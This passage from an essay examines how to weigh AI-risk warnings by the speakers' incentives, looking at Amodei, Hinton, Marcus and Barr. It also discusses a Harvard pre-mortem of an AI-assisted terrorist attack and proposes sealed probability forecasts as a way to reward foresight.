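An ulterior motive makes a warning weaker evidence of what the speaker believed, though the warning may still be true. Suppose 90 per cent of executives who feared a disaster would warn about it, and 60 per cent of those who didn't fear one would also warn, because it brought them attention or influence over new laws. A warning would then multiply the odds that an executive was afraid by only 1.5. If 30 per cent of the frightened executives would delay a profitable product, but only 3 per cent of the others, a delay would multiply the odds by ten.

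Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus told investors AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". This may be the least informative warning of all. Companies can be sued for leaving risks out of a prospectus, so their lawyers include every risk they can think of.

Amodei's actions are better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, and that it had begun working with some by November. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its "track record validates the overall strategy". Outsiders would need dates and amounts to check those sacrifices. His verdict on the strategy came before the outcome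 was known, and he was judging himself. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei described grave dangers and then essentially reaffirmed his commitment to racing. Amodei answers that authoritarian states would otherwise build powerful AI first. An executive who sincerely believed that would behave much like one who only wanted to win, so Amodei's decision to keep developing AI is weak evidence of whether he is sincere.

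The other three have interests too. Hinton was working part-time for Google when he made his forecast about radiologists, which was good publicity for the technology Google was developing. He left in 2023, partly so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Giving up the job is a reason to think his later warnings sincere, but not a reason to think them accurate. Marcus has books and a newsletter to sell, and a critic may lose his audience if he admits that things are going well. Barr has little to gain financially, but regulators have good reason to mention every possible crisis, because they get blamed for the ones they failed to mention and hardly ever for warnings that came to nothing.

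### The Harvard pre-mortem

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a paper that avoids some of these problems by describing a disaster in advance. They called the paper a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people assume that a failure has already happened and write down its likely causes. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007 as a way for teams to find flaws in a project. Members who would hesitate to criticise a plan find it easier to explain why it "failed".

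The Harvard researchers chose a terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. Stephen Casper, one of them, told the Harvard Gazette that an incident counts if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The researchers took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. Casper expects the attack to involve biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and the AI to be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a closed one with poor safeguards.

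The thresholds make the paper's prediction much more specific than most warnings. An attack that injured ten people could not later be counted as a success for the paper. An attack using a closed model with excellent safeguards would count against the prediction, and so would one using ordinary explosives. But any closed model that terrorists had managed to use would look poorly safeguarded afterwards. To avoid judging safeguards in hindsight, somebody would have to rate those of each leading model now and keep the ratings.

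It is also unclear how much AI must have helped for an attack to count. Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, said they had used AI to make bombs more lethal, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The article says that known cases have not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks that experts fear. But Boko Haram has many times killed more than 50 people in a single attack without AI. If it did so again after a commander asked a chatbot for advice, judges would have to decide whether the attack would have been nearly as deadly without the chatbot.

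In the interview, Casper was less definite about probability and timing. "Something's eventually going to happen," he said, and he thought there were credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not already. "Eventually" has no deadline, and a credible risk can exist without an attack. He was more precise about one step leading up to the attack. Open models usually run about six months behind closed ones, so he thought we might expect an open model with the hacking ability of this summer's best closed models by around Christmas. That will be easy to check within weeks, but it tests only his view of AI progress, not his view of terrorism.

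A pre-mortem is mainly a way to prepare, and Casper said the authors hoped either to help prevent the attack or to speed up a better-informed discussion afterwards. The scenario is not evidence of how likely an attack is, and its vivid detail can make one seem more probable. Such an attack would not necessarily be a collapse, since it could kill 60 people without any system failing. A collapse could also happen without a terrorist, for example if a crash among trading agents ruined several banks.

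### Does the test punish useful warnings?

This procedure gives little credit to a leader who says "this could go badly wrong, so take care", even if the advice was excellent. That seems unfair to people like Rajan, who gave a good warning about the financial system in 2005 without saying when it would fail. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* argues that the AI industry needs to anticipate unlikely failures even if it can't forecast them, just as people insure their houses without predicting a flood. Carpenter's proposal that insurers price imaginary AI disasters works on the same principle.

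This procedure applies only to people who claim to have foreseen an event. A vague warning should get no forecasting score, rather than a bad one. It may still have been useful, and a judge can test that by checking whether it pointed to a precaution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Barr's call for limits on agents could pass that test even if the bank run he imagined never happened.

Vague warnings can also do harm, so they shouldn't get credit automatically. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials warned that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction. Fear that Iraq would supply them helped lead to the 2003 invasion, but Iraq had no such weapons. The war killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians, according to a Homeland Security Newswire article on the history of such fears. Over the next two decades, terrorists produced only crude weapons. Nobody had to say how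 likely the danger was before acting on it, which made it hard to ask whether the response was proportionate.

A better version of the objection is that if journalists scored every public statement, cautious officials might stop warning anyone, while the loudest forecasters would carry on as before. This could easily happen, since officials have more to lose from a visible mistake than newsletter writers do. One remedy is to let officials give their probabilities in sealed forecasts like Sornette's, to be opened on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened. In public, they could still say only that banks should be careful. Anyone who later wanted credit for foresight would have to reveal all their sealed forecasts, including those that had turned out badly.
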